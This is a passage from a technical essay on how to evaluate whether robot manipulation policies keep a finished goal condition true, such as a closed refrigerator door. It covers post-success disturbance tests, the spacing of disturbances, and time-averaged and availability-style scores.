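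Only eight of 4,545 runs succeeded and then failed the final check. Many runs never succeeded, so a fairer denominator is the total of 3,348 reported successes, which gives a loss rate of about 0.24%. Three of the eight repeat the test cases of three others with a more capable recovery system, so there may be only five separate incidents, and none of their causes can be identified from the logs.

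In this experiment, a run ends at the first success and the software rejects any further commands, so the robot has no chance to undo its work. The results therefore don't show that programs keep goal conditions true hundreds of times more reliably than VLAs do. If the same rule had applied in trial 37, the arm would have stayed where it was, holding the mug against the plate, and the run would probably have passed the final check.

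Yi and colleagues don't describe a fixed period of simulated time between the success and the final check. If almost no time passes, an object that is about to topple won't have toppled yet. The ten-second cube episodes leave several seconds for things to go wrong, and the two-mug test leaves one second.

The tasks differ as well. Yi and colleagues used 30 tasks, while the mug result comes from a single task whose success rule a robot can satisfy before letting go. A program can also finish once it has opened the gripper and moved the arm away, whereas a learned policy produces another action each time the software queries it. Programs may therefore do better even in a test that lets them continue, but this experiment can't show that because it stops them at success.

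The eight runs are more useful as a rough estimate of how often a goal condition stops being true after success while the robot stays still, though the period they cover may be very short. This seems to happen rarely, at least with LIBERO's tabletop objects.

### Why a success comes undone

These results suggest several causes that need different fixes. In some runs, the checker reports success too early. In others, the task is finished but the policy keeps moving the robot. Occasionally, an object falls or slides on its own.

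Success can be registered too early when the rule accepts contact without release, as with the mugs. *RobotWorld* (2026), a benchmark for AI models that operate robots, describes a similar case in which the model Opus 5.5 was placing a white mug and requested a gripper release lasting 15 steps. Success was registered after the first step, and the run ended with 14 steps left. The robot did nothing wrong, but the recording ended too early to show whether the mug would stand by itself.

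A condition can also be true only temporarily. Jiang and colleagues gave robots a new instruction partway through a task and then recorded 300 more steps, even if the robot succeeded sooner. In three of the longer LIBERO tasks, the new instruction changed the required final state of the scene. A VLA called DM0.5 met the new goal for ten observations in a row in 64.9% of 450 runs, but met it at the end in only one run (0.22%). For π0.5, the figures were 62.9% and 0.67%.

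Most of those robots had met the new goal incidentally, while still following the old instruction. If the new goal is an open drawer, for example, a robot still following the old instruction to close it will satisfy the new goal until the drawer shuts. Jiang and colleagues checked this on a selection of tasks by restoring the same moment twice and continuing once with the old instruction and once with the new one. With the new instruction, 40 of 94 runs met the new goal for ten observations in a row. In 37 of those 40 cases, the robot did so with the old instruction too. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well VLAs preserve finished work, but they show that a robot can easily satisfy a short holding rule while merely passing through the goal state.

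When the task really is finished, the usual problem is that the policy has no signal to stop. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (Jang, Choi et al., 2026) traces this to the training data. Each demonstration ends when the task is complete, and some teams also delete the steps in which the robot stands still, so the data contains no examples in which the right action is to hold position.

Removing the instruction doesn't solve this. Jang and colleagues gave six policies an empty instruction in a simulated kitchen, with 200 starting scenes for each policy. All six started moving in every episode, and five of them completed an unrequested task in 30.5% to 94.0% of episodes. These tests began from fresh scenes, so they don't measure what a policy does after a success, but they suggest that a policy is unlikely to stop moving just because it has no task left.

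Training by trial and error can leave the same gap. *SEES* (2026), a system for improving VLAs through practice in simulation, rewards only the first confirmed completion of a short task and then ends the episode, so the policy gets no reward for leaving the result undisturbed. For longer tasks, an added component decides when to stop by predicting when each step is complete, then hands over to the next step. The VLA's parameters stay frozen while this component learns, so developers can add this stopping ability to an existing policy without retraining it.

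An evaluator with a simulator can tell these causes apart with little extra work by running the scene twice from the saved state at the first success, once with the policy acting and once with the robot holding still. If the condition breaks even when the robot holds still, the cause is either the objects themselves or a slipping grip. If it breaks only when the policy acts, the cause depends on whether the robot was still touching the object at the first success. If it was, the check probably came too early, and the fairest test restarts the clock once the robot has let go. If the robot had already let go, it came back and disturbed the finished work.

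None of these studies reports that full breakdown. For the two-mug task, it would show how many of the 31 broken runs were ordinary placements that the checker counted as successes a moment too early.

### Is it unfair to run a policy past its demonstrations?

It is fair to count some losses of the goal condition against a policy even when its demonstrations stop at success. In trial 37, the gripper was still closed around the mug, so the robot hadn't finished a normal placement. It still had to let go and move away. A person demonstrating the task would have little reason to put a mug down, keep hold of it and lift it again.

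The cube experiment gives a better test because its policies had some training in staying still. When a 50-step prediction extended past the end of a demonstration, Ge and colleagues filled the remaining entries with the robot's final pose and last gripper command. The policies therefore learned to predict, near the end of each demonstration, that the arm should stay where it was. The dense policies still lost one success in ten. This training covered only what the robot saw before the demonstration ended, so a small drift afterwards could still take it somewhere unfamiliar.

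The later steps become unfamiliar to the policy because the robot moves away from the completed scene, not because they come late in the episode. Ge and colleagues' policies take camera images and the robot's own position as input, with no clock. A stacked cube with the arm just above it therefore looks much the same at step 100 as at step 180, provided nothing has moved.

Developers can also supply the missing examples. Jang and colleagues replaced the instruction in about 15% of training samples with an empty, neutral or random one, and made holding still the correct action. On normal instructions, the three resulting policies succeeded in 91.5% to 95.0% of episodes, compared with 92.5% for a policy trained without the change, so the extra examples didn't obviously reduce performance. When given no real task, the robots never touched anything, but only one of the three policies reliably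 kept its arm in place. These policies learned to hold still when an instruction contained no task, which isn't the same as recognising that a task is finished.

The objection does affect how we should describe a failure. A VLA that knocks over its own work after success may be very good at the task and only lack a way to stop, so it would be wrong to call that poor grasping or placement. But for a user whose mug ends up on the floor, the result is just as bad whichever part of the system was missing.

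A reasonable compromise is to test the system people would use. If the developer provides a learned stop, a timer or a separate program that determines when the task is complete, the evaluator should leave it on and keep recording after the robot stops. Otherwise, the evaluator should let the policy keep acting and state this in the report.

Rewarding robots for stopping can leave them unable to restore the goal condition if it is later broken. Ge and colleagues' learned stop ends control for the rest of the episode, which is ideal when nobody touches the cubes, but the robot would not respond if someone knocked the top cube off a second later. In an undisturbed scene, a robot that has switched itself off gets the same score as one that is standing still but ready to act, even though only the second could keep a refrigerator door closed in a busy kitchen.

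## Disturbing the scene after success

An evaluator can deliberately break the goal condition and record whether the robot restores it, which distinguishes a robot that is ready to act from one that has switched itself off. Few published tests do this, and most of them change the scene while the robot is still working on its task, but their designs are still a good guide to what a test after success needs.

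### Running the test

Before disturbing the scene, the evaluator confirms that the robot has finished. If the task was to close a refrigerator door, g(t) must equal 1, the gripper must no longer touch the door, and the arm must have moved away. In trial 37 of the two-mug task, the gripper still held the mug, so pulling the mug away would have tested how the robot handles an interrupted placement rather than whether it restores a finished one.

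The evaluator then waits for a fixed time, say ten seconds, because some policies soon break the condition themselves, as OpenVLA-OFT often did with the mugs. If someone had moved a mug immediately after each success, it would have been unclear which breaks the disturbance had caused. If the condition fails during the wait, the evaluator records the loss and does not disturb the run. The wait also lets a learned stop or a timer take effect.

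Next, the evaluator makes the change, for example by pulling the door open to 40 degrees, and checks that g(t) has dropped to 0. This check is easy to neglect. *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (Galanti, Shah and Dao, 2026) includes a task in which a robot arm puts a doll in a green bowl and the evaluator moves the bowl after the arm lets go. If the doll is already in the bowl, it moves with the bowl, so the condition "doll in green bowl" stays true and a robot that does nothing passes. The task description requires the arm to make a correction, which suggests that the doll ended up outside the bowl, but it doesn't state that the move broke the condition.

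A good log records separately whether the moment for the disturbance arrived and whether the change took effect. *Towards a Systematic Study of Embodied System 2 over Full Task Execution* (Wei, Fang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SCOPER-bench, a set of simulated household tasks, and the benchmark records both. If a disturbance never occurred, the run provides no evidence of recovery, even if the task succeeded. Yi and colleagues likewise checked that the disturbances in their LIBERO experiments took effect.

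The robot must also still be able to reach the goal. If a mug rolls off the far side of the table, no policy can put it back. The most convincing way to show that a repair is possible is to carry one out. For SCOPER-bench, a scripted "teacher" program with full access to the simulator's state must finish each task with the failures switched on. On a real robot, a person could steer the arm by remote control from the same disturbed scene. That run also shows roughly how long a repair takes, which helps in choosing a deadline.

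After the disturbance, the evaluator records until that deadline while the robot's controller keeps running and nobody touches the scene. Saving the whole goal signal takes no more effort than saving a yes or no, and the evaluator needs the whole signal to calculate recovery latency.

One more precaution is to repeat the run without the disturbance. *LIBERO-MAX* and *CALVIN-MAX*, two benchmarks that introduce events in the middle of a task, compare paired runs with and without the event. The pair matters after success too, because a policy that never stops moving may push the door shut by accident. If the arm comes back to the door in both runs, the robot probably wasn't responding to the disturbance. Some doors also close by themselves, so the evaluator needs runs in which the robot holds still. For the refrigerator, this gives four runs:

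| | Controller keeps running | Robot holds still |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluator opens the door | Does the robot close it again? | Does the door swing shut by itself? |
| Evaluator leaves the door alone | Does the robot open it again? | Does the door drift open? |

In a simulator, all four can start from the same state, saved just before the disturbance. On a real robot they have to be separate trials, so the evaluator needs several of each to average out small differences in how the door and arm came to rest.

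### Choosing what to change

Reopening a door or drawer is a good first disturbance because it returns the scene to something close to its starting state. The robot has just shown that it can close the door, so if it doesn't close it again, it has probably stopped, can't see the door from where it is, or has its arm in an unfamiliar position.

Displacing an object is harder to interpret because the object may land where the policy has never had to pick it up, so a failure could reflect poor grasping. Moving a mug to 35 mm from the plate's centre, just past the limit in the two-mug task, breaks the condition, but the robot would have to notice a very small change. Moving the mug 20 cm onto the bare table is easy to notice but may call for a different grasp. Using both sizes of displacement shows whether the robot misses small changes or can't repair large ones. Evaluators can report the size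 of a disturbance in the same units as the goal by using f(x(t)), which measures how far the scene is inside or outside the threshold.

Making a clean object dirty again leads to a much longer repair. A robot that has washed a bowl and put it on the table has to carry it back to the sink, wash it and return it to the table. If a device is switched off, the robot may only have to press a button, but the change can be hard to see. A dark desk lamp is obvious, whereas a switched-off slow cooker may differ only by a small light. Switching off a device is therefore a good test of whether the robot checks on its work, provided that the change is visible in its camera images.

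The timing of the disturbance determines which part of the system is tested. If the evaluator changes the scene while the robot is moving on to its next step, the policy is still running. If the change comes after the robot has let go but before it declares the task finished, a system with a final check can still detect it. After that declaration, the robot can respond only if something keeps monitoring the scene or restarts the system. A household robot will spend most of its time in this last situation, and existing tests cover it least.

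Whether the robot sees the disturbance happen makes little difference to a policy without memory, which responds only to how the scene looks now, but it can matter a lot to a system with memory. Wei, Fang and colleagues built a system that stores facts about the scene and keeps them, even when the objects are out of view, until a new image contradicts them. This is sensible because most things stay put while nobody looks. But if the robot leaves the kitchen and someone uses the clean bowl, the bowl is still stored as clean until the robot goes back to look.

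Evaluators can therefore hide the event, or hide both the event and its result until the robot checks. Galanti and colleagues ran a test similar to the first kind. They told a robot that they would shuffle some objects while it couldn't see, and that it should then restore the original arrangement. The arm turned its wrist camera away from the table, and someone covered the other camera during the shuffle. When the view returned, the robot put everything back in all five trials. Because they had told it to expect the change, the result shows that it could remember and rebuild an arrangement, but not that it would have noticed the change unprompted.

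### What existing tests have found

An early example is in *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a way of training policies that produce a sequence of actions by gradually removing noise from a random one. In one real-robot task, an arm pushes a T-shaped block onto a target and then moves its tip to a separate end zone. The researchers moved the block after the pushing stage was complete, while the arm was on its way to the end zone. The robot immediately changed course, pushed the block back onto the target and then continued to the end zone. None of the demonstrations had included this behaviour.

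A likely explanation is that the policy chose its actions from the most recent observations, so a displaced block looked like one that still needed pushing. This would be reactive maintenance without an explicit maintenance goal. But the evidence is one demonstration, which Chi and colleagues ran separately from the trials behind their 95% success rate on this task. The robot also still had a stage to complete when the block was moved, and nobody moved the block after the arm had reached the end zone and finished the task.

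*PRTS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which people interfere more persistently. PRTS is a VLA that learns during training to estimate how likely an action is to lead to the instructed goal. The tests cover four real-robot tasks: throwing away paper, packing shoes, placing a block and assembling gears. A person repeatedly moves the objects after the robot has committed to an action, and in one case the robot has to repeat a placement that had appeared complete. Selected runs like these show that a policy can recover, but evaluators need to count the disturbances and recoveries to find out how often it does.

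Galanti and colleagues tested three systems on the green-bowl task, with five trials each. Their own system, Pigey, uses a large AI model to plan the task, choose among ready-made robot skills and check the results. It succeeded in all five trials. The VLA π0.5, which was given the instruction directly, failed all five, as did TiPToP, a planner that works out a complete pick-and-place movement in advance. The 95% Wilson interval runs from about 57% to 100% for five successes out of five, and from 0% to about 43% for none out of five. The difference is therefore unlikely to be luck, but Pigey's true success rate could be far below 100%. Pigey would need 35 successes in a row to put the lower end of its interval above 90%.

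TiPToP and π0.5 also scored zero for different reasons. TiPToP doesn't observe the scene while carrying out its plan, so it couldn't respond to a bowl that moved afterwards. π0.5 keeps taking in new images, but it may have failed before the disturbance. Across all 30 tasks in the study, it failed in 125 of 150 trials, and in 86 of those the first fatal error was choosing the wrong target. When the instruction was to put the doll in the bowl that matched its colour, it succeeded in two of five trials. So its zero on the green-bowl task doesn't show that it put the doll in the right bowl and then ignored the change.

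Pigey probably succeeded in large part because its software rejects any attempt to declare the task finished unless the system has just taken a new look at the scene. If the evaluator moves the bowl before that look, the new image shows the problem and the model can correct it. The control loop ends once the task is declared finished. The five successes are therefore evidence that a final check helps, but they don't show what would happen if someone moved the bowl a minute after that.

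SCOPER-bench is much larger, with 870 tasks in two simulators, BEHAVIOR and ProcTHOR. It tests only the high-level controller, which uses images to choose the next skill, such as "pick up" or "open". The same rule-based program carries out the skills for every controller by changing the simulator's state directly. All controllers have the same physical abilities, so failures mostly reflect their perception and decisions.

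Three of the benchmark's 35 task templates include a disturbance. Each of the three has ten tasks in each simulator, for a total of 60, and longer tasks that combine several templates may contain more disturbances. In one template, a bowl becomes dirty again after the robot has washed it. In another, an object moves after the robot has put it down. In the third, a cabinet closes before the robot has put an object inside. The goal in that template is to have the object inside and the cabinet closed, so the disturbance meets one condition and makes the other harder to meet, but doesn't undo finished work.

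An episode succeeds only if the controller calls "stop" and all the goal conditions hold at that point. A controller that washes the bowl, misses the new dirt and stops therefore fails, as it should. But "stop" also ends all physical action, so every disturbance comes before the controller declares the task finished.

GPT-6 Astra had the best overall results, completing 50.5% of the BEHAVIOR tasks and 35.1% of the ProcTHOR tasks. On the tasks that test recovery, it completed 76.2% and 43.9%. Only 30 of the 130 recovery tasks in each simulator involve the disturbances, and Wei, Fang and colleagues report results only for the group as a whole. The other 100 involve problems such as a slipped grasp, a door that closes only partway, or a faucet that is already running at the start. On BEHAVIOR, Astra passed 99 recovery tasks and failed 31, so it could have passed anywhere from none to all 30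 of the disturbance tasks.

Weak evidence suggests that the recovery group's results mainly reflect the other problems. Wei, Fang and colleagues gave a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, software that compares images from before and after each of its actions and organises a repair if the action failed. Without these checks and repairs, success on the recovery group fell from 65.4% to 21.5% on BEHAVIOR and from 39.2% to 27.7% on ProcTHOR. Removing the stored facts about the scene, which should help in noticing changes that the robot didn't cause, changed success by less than one percentage point in either simulator. Checking its own actions clearly helps a robot deal with failed ones, but it may not be enough when something changes later. Separate results for the 60 disturbance tasks would show whether it is enough.

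### How far apart disturbances must be

A single disturbance tests whether the robot restores the condition once. The evaluator has to repeat the disturbance to test whether the robot keeps restoring it, but the timing of the repeats can make the test impossible to pass.

K-maintainability, mentioned earlier with the robot that must keep its path clear, makes this precise. Baral, Eiter and colleagues (2008) develop the idea in *Maintenance Goals of Agents in a Dynamic Environment*. Their model contains a set of possible states, some of which satisfy the condition, and a policy that chooses an action in each state. Outside events can also change the state, so the policy's actions and these events together determine which states the system can reach. The policy k-maintains the condition if, from each of these reachable states, it gets to one that satisfies the condition within k steps, as long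 as no outside event interferes during those steps.

The proviso about interference keeps the test fair to the robot. But the definition is lenient in another way, because it requires the system only to reach a good state, not to stay in one. A robot that kept opening and closing the refrigerator would satisfy it for a small k. A practical test should therefore also require the condition to hold for some time after each repair.

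The same reasoning limits how closely disturbances can be spaced. Let r be the shortest time in which the robot could restore the condition after a disturbance, given how fast its arm can move. If the evaluator repeats the disturbance at gaps shorter than r, each new disturbance comes before the robot can finish repairing the last one and puts the scene back into a state that takes at least r to repair. The condition then stays false for as long as the disturbances continue, whatever the robot does, so the best possible policy gets the same score as a robot that is switched off.

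The gaps must therefore be at least r, and in practice they should be longer. If the test allows k seconds for a repair, where k is at least r, and then requires the condition to hold for h seconds, the rule becomes:

dᵢ₊₁ − dᵢ ≥ k + h.

The last disturbance must also come at least k + h seconds before the recording ends. If the evaluator takes a few seconds to open the door, the gap starts when they let go of the door. The argument depends on every disturbance working, so it doesn't cover a robot that holds the door shut by leaning against it.

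Suppose the arm needs at least 8 seconds to reach the refrigerator door and 4 seconds to push it shut, so r is 12 seconds. An evaluator who opened the door every 10 seconds would learn nothing about the robot. If the robot has 30 seconds to close the door and must then keep it closed for 10 seconds, the disturbances have to be at least 40 seconds apart. If the robot first closes the door at 60 seconds and the evaluator waits another 10 seconds before opening it, a ten-minute recording has room for 13 disturbances.

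Random timing is more realistic, but some disturbances will arrive before the robot has had time to repair the previous one. If disturbances arrive independently at an average of one a minute, the chance that at least t seconds pass before the next one is e^(−t/60). For a 30-second repair, that is about 61%, so roughly four in ten disturbances would be followed by another before the 30 seconds were up. The evaluator can set a minimum gap, or score only the disturbances followed by a long enough quiet period. The evaluator can also wait until the robot has restored the condition before disturbing the scene again. No disturbance can then interrupt a repair, but faster robots face more disturbances, so the fair comparison is the share that each robot repairs.

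A limit on the number of actions can cause the same problem. The simplest SCOPER-bench tasks allow 24 calls to the high-level controller, and washing a bowl again takes several. If the bowl becomes dirty near the end, a slow but correct controller may run out of calls before it finishes. Across the whole benchmark, 58.6% of Astra's failed episodes reached the limit. A test of restoring a condition should reset the limit at each disturbance, so that a slow first success doesn't leave fewer calls for the repair.

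### Which robots get as far as the disturbance

An evaluator can disturb the scene after success only in trials where the robot succeeds. Tests of mid-task problems have a similar difficulty. *MAGMA-Bench* triggers a fault only if the policy reaches the stage at which the fault is due. This prevents an evaluator from counting a recovery from a fault that never occurred, but it also means that different policies face different sets of faults.

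Suppose two policies each try to close a refrigerator door in 100 episodes. The first closes it 90 times and restores it in 45 of the 90 disturbed runs. The second closes it only 40 times, perhaps when the refrigerator is in the easiest position, and restores it 28 times. The second has the higher restoration rate, 70% against 50%, but this may be because its scenes were easier. Reporting each policy's attempts, valid disturbances and restorations lets readers see the problem. Comparing the policies only on starting scenes where both succeeded would remove part of it.

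The evaluator could also have a script close the door and then let each policy take over from the same finished scene, so that every policy faces the same disturbances. But the arm would start where the script left it, and a second attempt may be difficult because of where a policy leaves its own arm.

*RoboRecover* gives reason to take that possibility seriously. Success rates on LIBERO were at least 85.17% from a normal start but at most 64.40% from a disrupted state, which shows that success from the usual starting position is a poor guide to success from elsewhere. The disrupted states were in the middle of a task, however, so these figures don't measure how often a policy would restore a finished one.

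If a robot leaves the reopened door alone, two extra runs can narrow down the reason. In the first, the evaluator restarts the policy with the same instruction and leaves the arm where it is. If the robot now closes the door, the cause was a stop signal or something in its memory. In the second, the evaluator also moves the arm back to its starting position. If only this run succeeds, the policy can close the door, but not from where the arm had ended up. If both runs fail, the robot may lack the skill to close the door from that angle.

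### "Close the door" and "keep the door closed"

After a robot has finished its task, the instruction no longer settles what it should do. As with the drawer earlier, "close the door" doesn't require the robot to keep the door closed afterwards, so a robot that ignores a later reopening hasn't failed. In the mid-task tests, however, the instruction is still in force when the disturbance happens. If a SCOPER-bench controller has to wash a bowl and put it on the table, and the bowl gets dirty before the controller has finished, delivering the dirty bowl doesn't satisfy the instruction. The T-shaped block also moved before the robot had completed its task.

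An evaluator can run the same disturbance under two instructions, "close the refrigerator door" and "keep the refrigerator door closed until I come back". The robot has to close the door again only under the second. Under the first, the evaluator should record what the robot does without counting it as a success or a failure.

Comparing results under the ongoing and one-off instructions helps show whether a robot is responding to the request. A robot that closes the reopened door in 80% of runs under both instructions is good at restoring the condition, but it is probably reacting to the sight of an open door and would close it whether or not anyone wanted that. A robot that closes it in 80% of runs under the ongoing instruction and 10% under the one-off instruction is responding to what the person asked for. The difference matters because people often open doors deliberately, and a robot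 that always closes them is a nuisance.

Current VLAs may well behave the same whether they are told "close the door" or "keep the door closed". When Galanti and colleagues gave π0.5 different instructions in the same scene, such as fetching the vegetarian item or the dangerous one, it made almost the same movements each time. Instructions to watch over something are also likely to be rare in its training data, since a demonstration normally ends when the task is done. A VLA that fails under "keep the door closed" may therefore not have understood the instruction. Testing it under "close the door" as well shows whether it closes the door again without being told to keep it closed.

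Systems with a separate planner can represent the difference more easily. Software by Wei, Fang and colleagues keeps a list of what the instruction requires and marks each item as required, ongoing or conditional. Once the robot has visibly met an ongoing requirement, the software treats it as satisfied only for the moment and keeps monitoring it. This is close to a maintenance goal in the older agent languages. In SCOPER-bench, however, the monitoring lasts only until the controller calls "stop", and Pigey has a similar command to declare a task complete.

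A robot given an ongoing instruction shouldn't use such a command when the door first closes. It needs a way to wait and look again, and the instruction needs an end, such as a time or the person's return. Without an end, the robot can never finish, and the evaluator can't say when it should stop.

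## Scoring the share of time a condition holds

If someone asks a robot to keep the refrigerator closed until they return, the evaluator can measure what share of that period the door spends closed. The satisfaction fraction, s, is the average of the goal signal g(t) over a stated window of time. For a window that starts at time a and lasts W seconds:

s = (1/W) ∫ g(t) dt, from t = a to t = a + W.

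Because g(t) is either 0 or 1, the integral is the number of seconds the condition holds. In a simulator that checks the condition at every step, s is the fraction of steps in the window where g(t) = 1.

In the ten-minute refrigerator record, the door was closed for a total of 470 seconds. It first closed at 60 seconds, so the post-success window is 540 seconds and the satisfaction fraction is 470/540 = 0.870. Measured from the start of the recording, the fraction is 470/600 = 0.783. This lower figure depends on both how quickly the robot reached the goal and how well the result lasted. A robot that took 130 seconds to close the door and then kept it closed would also score 0.783 from the start of the recording, but 1.000 from first success. A test of maintenance should therefore start the window at first success and report the time to first success separately.

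The window should also be equally long for every robot. Suppose all episodes stop at 600 seconds, and two robots each close a door that reopens 50 seconds later and stays open. The one that closed it at 60 seconds scores 50/540 = 0.09, while the one that closed it at 500 seconds scores 50/100 = 0.50 only because it was slower and so had a shorter window.

### The same ratio in reliability engineering

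Engineers call the same ratio availability and use it to describe how dependable a machine or power supply is. Electropedia's *availability factor* (2017), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, defines it as the time a system is up divided by the whole period considered. The refrigerator counts as "up" while it is closed.

Availability is also commonly written with averages:

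availability = mean up time / (mean up time + mean down time).

The record contains three outages, of 45, 15 and 10 seconds, so the mean down time is 70/3 = 23.3 seconds. The mean up time is 470/3 = 156.7 seconds, and 156.7 / (156.7 + 23.3) = 0.870, as before. The door had four closed periods, but the last was still running when the recording stopped, so we divide the up time by the number of outages. Dividing it by four would wrongly give a share of 0.834.

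This version makes it easier to see how different robots can get the same score. If the door came open ten times as often and the robot closed it ten times as fast, availability would still be 0.870. This version can also lead people to treat the result as a forecast, which three outages are too few to support. Electropedia's *steady state unavailability* (2024) gives the matching formula for the long-run share of time that a system is down, and notes that it applies only under certain conditions. Those conditions may not hold if, for example, the robot's battery is running low and it repairs the door more slowly in the second hour than in the first.

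Electropedia's general definition of availability allows some intervals to count as neither up nor down. The few seconds when the evaluator is pulling the door open are a good candidate, since no robot could have the door closed then. Time when a person has the door open to take out the milk is another. Excluded seconds count in neither the numerator nor the denominator. Evaluators need to write down the exclusions before the test, because otherwise they could explain away almost any bad stretch.

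### The evaluator sets part of the score

Suppose the evaluator opens the door once every T seconds and the robot always takes r seconds to close it, with r less than T. The door is open for r seconds out of every T, so:

s = 1 − r/T.

A robot that needs 30 seconds to close a door scores 0.90 if the evaluator opens the door every 300 seconds and 0.50 if the evaluator opens it every 60 seconds. A robot three times as fast scores 0.83 on the 60-second schedule, below the slower robot's 0.90 on the 300-second schedule. So a satisfaction fraction means little unless the evaluator also publishes the schedule of disturbances.

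The score also depends on the type of schedule. If the evaluator reopens the door G seconds after the robot closes it, the score is G/(G + r). This is the availability formula with a mean up time chosen by the evaluator. With G = 60 seconds, the 30-second robot scores 0.67. A robot that needs 60 seconds scores 0.50, but it would score 0 on a fixed 60-second schedule because the evaluator would reopen the door just as the robot finished closing it.

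Fixing the schedule before comparing robots removes the unfairness. *LIBERO-Industry* (2026), a benchmark of manipulation under industrial constraints, fixes the timing, deadlines, random seeds and settling period before comparing policies, and forbids retuning the timing for an individual policy. It also reports success rates at a range of deadlines.

A maintenance test could similarly report s for several values of T. The robot that takes 30 seconds to make a repair would score 0.50, 0.75 and 0.90 at T = 60, 120 and 300 seconds. Readers could work out the repair time as r = T(1 − s), which is 30 seconds in all three cases. A longer estimate at T = 60 would suggest that frequent disturbances slow the robot down, perhaps because its arm has not yet moved back from the last repair.

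### Comparing the robot with one that does nothing

Some of the 0.870 would have happened without any maintenance. The door stayed closed from 60 to 200 seconds, when the evaluator first opened it. If a robot did nothing after its first success and the door then stayed open, it would still score 140/540 = 0.259. This is the passive baseline, b. The evaluator can rescale the score so that the baseline becomes 0 and a door that never opens becomes 1:

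(s − b) / (1 − b) = (0.870 − 0.259) / (1 − 0.259) = 0.825.

The door would have been open for 400 seconds with the passive robot and was open for 70 with the active one. The active robot reduced the open time by 330 seconds, or 82.5%. A negative score means the robot did worse than one that stood still.

The rescaled score changes a lot if the door closes by itself. Suppose it swings shut 20 seconds after each disturbance and otherwise stays closed. A passive robot would then leave it open for only 40 seconds, for a baseline of 500/540 = 0.926. The same record, with its 70 open seconds, would now get a rescaled score of −0.75, perhaps because the arm kept getting in the way of the door. The raw score is 0.870 in both cases, even though the robot did most of the work of keeping the door closed in the first case and kept it open longer in the second.

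Rescaling works badly when a robot that does nothing already scores close to 1. With a baseline of 0.98, a passive robot leaves the door open for about 11 of the 540 seconds, so each extra open second lowers the rescaled score by about 0.09. If nothing disturbs a cup on a shelf, the baseline is 1 and the formula divides by zero. In such cases, the number of seconds the condition was false for each robot is a better measure to report.

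A robot also cannot get a rescaled score of 1 once someone opens the door. In the earlier example, the arm needed at least 12 seconds to reach the door and push it shut. With two disturbances, even a robot that took the minimum time and prevented the later drift would leave the door open for 24 seconds, so its rescaled score would be 0.94. Evaluators could publish that maximum next to the result.

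### What an average hides

The satisfaction fraction depends only on the total length of the outages. The three outages in the refrigerator record total 70 seconds, but one outage of 70 seconds or seventy outages of one second would give the same fraction, 0.870.

| After first success | Satisfaction fraction | Number of outages | Longest outage | Share closed in the worst 60 s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
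| The refrigerator record | 0.870 | 3 | 45 s | 0.25 |
| One long outage | 0.870 | 1 | 70 s | 0.00 |
| Short outages, evenly spaced | 0.870 | 70 | 1 s | 0.87 |

None of these would spoil any food, because ten minutes is too short. Over a week, however, a refrigerator left open once for six hours has the same satisfaction fraction, 0.964, as one opened for 30 seconds 720 times, or about a hundred times a day, although milk is much more likely to spoil in the first.

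Operators of online services have the same problem. *Meaningful Availability* (Hauer, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2020) describes how Google measures the availability of its office software. It compares a service that fails for 10 seconds every hour with one that fails for six hours once a quarter. Both are down for six hours over a 90-day quarter, but users can retry after a 10-second failure, while a six-hour failure takes up most of their working day.

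Their remedy is to score the worst stretch of each length. For example, the evaluator slides a 60-second window along the record, calculates the share of up time at every position, and keeps the lowest value. The evaluator repeats this for other lengths. On the refrigerator record, the worst 60 seconds score 0.25, the worst 120 score 0.63, the worst 240 score 0.71, and the full 540 score 0.87. The worst score is 0 for every window length up to 45 seconds, because the longest outage lasted 45 seconds. Hauer and colleagues prove that doubling the window length never lowers the worst score, although smaller increases can.

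Google Drive and Hangouts had the same overall availability in one month. The worst-window scores showed that much of Hangouts' downtime came from a single episode of about four hours, while Drive had many short failures, so engineers would have to look for different causes. Similarly, a robot that once took a long time to notice an open door needs a different fix from one that never pushes the door far enough to latch.

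Cost weights give each outage a penalty that depends on its length. For a refrigerator, the penalty might be the number of seconds beyond the first 30, since a short opening does little harm. The three records in the table would then have penalties of 15, 40 and 0, making the record with the single long outage the worst. For a gate that keeps a toddler off the stairs, each opening might have a penalty of 1, since the child may get through during even a brief opening. The penalties would then be 3, 1 and 70, making the record with the single long outage the best. Which robot is better at keeping a door closed therefore depends on what the closed door is for.

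The size of the failure matters too. Hauer and colleagues object that ordinary time-based measures weigh a partial outage the same as a total one, and an outage at night the same as one at the busiest time of day. Likewise, g(t) = 0 whether a refrigerator door is open by a centimetre or wide open.

### Time-averaged scores in simulated control

For years, reinforcement learning researchers have scored policies by averaging over time, mostly on simpler tasks than housework. *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018) introduced simulated tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart, catching a ball in a cup and making a jointed figure walk. In nearly all of them, the policy receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. An episode lasts 1,000 steps even if the policy reaches the goal sooner, so the total score is between 0 and 1,000.

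Some tasks use only rewards of 0 and 1. In ball-in-cup, for example, the reward is 1 while the ball is in the cup and 0 otherwise. Dividing the total reward by 1,000 then gives exactly the satisfaction fraction from the start of the episode, so it has the same weakness as the 0.783 figure. A score of 850 could come from a policy that took 150 steps to catch the ball and kept it, or from one that caught it after 50 steps and later lost it for 100. Even an excellent policy needs time to reach the goal, and *dm_control* (2020), a later description of the same tasks, notes that a perfect 1,000 is usually impossible but that a score below 800 is certainly not the best possible.

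The pole task has versions that help separate the two abilities. In "swingup", the pole starts hanging down, so the policy has to raise it and then balance it. In "balance", the pole starts near upright, so nearly all of the score reflects keeping it there. A household test could do the same by starting some episodes with the refrigerator already closed.

Tassa and colleagues also provide a function that gives partial credit for being close to the goal. It returns 1 inside the target range and a value that falls with distance outside it. For a door, the credit might fall linearly from 1 at the threshold for "closed" to 0 at 40 degrees beyond it. A door that is slightly ajar would then score higher than one that is wide open.

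Partial credit can give a high score to a robot that never meets the goal condition. A door that stays 4 degrees beyond the threshold for the whole test would score 0.90, more than the 0.870 in the refrigerator record, even though it never closed. Partial credit is useful in training because it indicates how to improve a policy, but a test should also report the plain satisfaction fraction.

A robot can also score a high average by physically holding the condition in place, for example by leaning on the refrigerator door all day. The Control Suite's stacking task rewards the policy only when a box is at the target and the gripper is away from it. *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (2026), which trains policies on twelve of the suite's tasks, subtracts a penalty for the size of each action so that policies learn to use less effort. An evaluator could report effort next to the satisfaction fraction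 to distinguish a robot that constantly pushes the door from one that latched it well.

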